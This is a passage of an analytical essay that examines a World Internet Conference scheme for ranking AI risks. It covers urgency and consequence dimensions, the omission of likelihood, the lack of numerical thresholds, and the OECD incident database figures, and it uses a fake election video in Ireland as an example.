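The same kind of risk can call for different responses. Before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a fake video made it appear that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. It had to come down quickly, and it did after people reported it. A gradual loss of trust in all news would require years of monitoring, because removing any one video would hardly affect it. A ranking that gives misinformation a single place combines these two problems.

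The World Internet Conference puts advances that could lead to superintelligence in the third row. It wants developers to proceed cautiously until they have established that such systems are safe and controllable. AGI could be urgent under this scheme before it has harmed anyone, because urgency depends on the time left to intervene as well as the damage so far. A platform can remove fake videos while a developer tests its next model, without anyone first deciding which danger is greater.

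However, the scheme's two dimensions don't include likelihood. The World Internet Conference calls the likelihood of catastrophic and existential risks uncertain, and judges their consequences by how bad they could be. Governments can therefore use the scheme without relying on a probability that nobody can check. But they would need some way to exclude far-fetched disasters, or anyone who imagined a terrible enough outcome could demand tests to prevent it. This is a milder form of Pascal's mugging, since testing a technology is usually less of a burden than abandoning it.

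There are no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences. Two officials could agree on every fact about AGI and still classify it differently. One might call it urgent because there is little time to prepare, while the other might give more weight to the lack of deaths so far. Their classification would determine whether developers had to prove a system safe before releasing it or governments only monitored its effects.

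The evidence on urgency favours harms that appear in the news. The World Internet Conference considers misuse, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing problems, partly because of a database of media reports run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The database recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, and passed the 2025 total in the first eight months of 2026. The conference cautions that changes in media coverage and in how the database collects reports can affect these totals. The database is good evidence that present harms are widespread, but it could include an existential catastrophe only as a hazard, because nobody would be left to record the event.

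The World Internet Conference accepts that resources are limited and that governments will have to make trade-offs, but it does not suggest how to divide a budget among the four responses.
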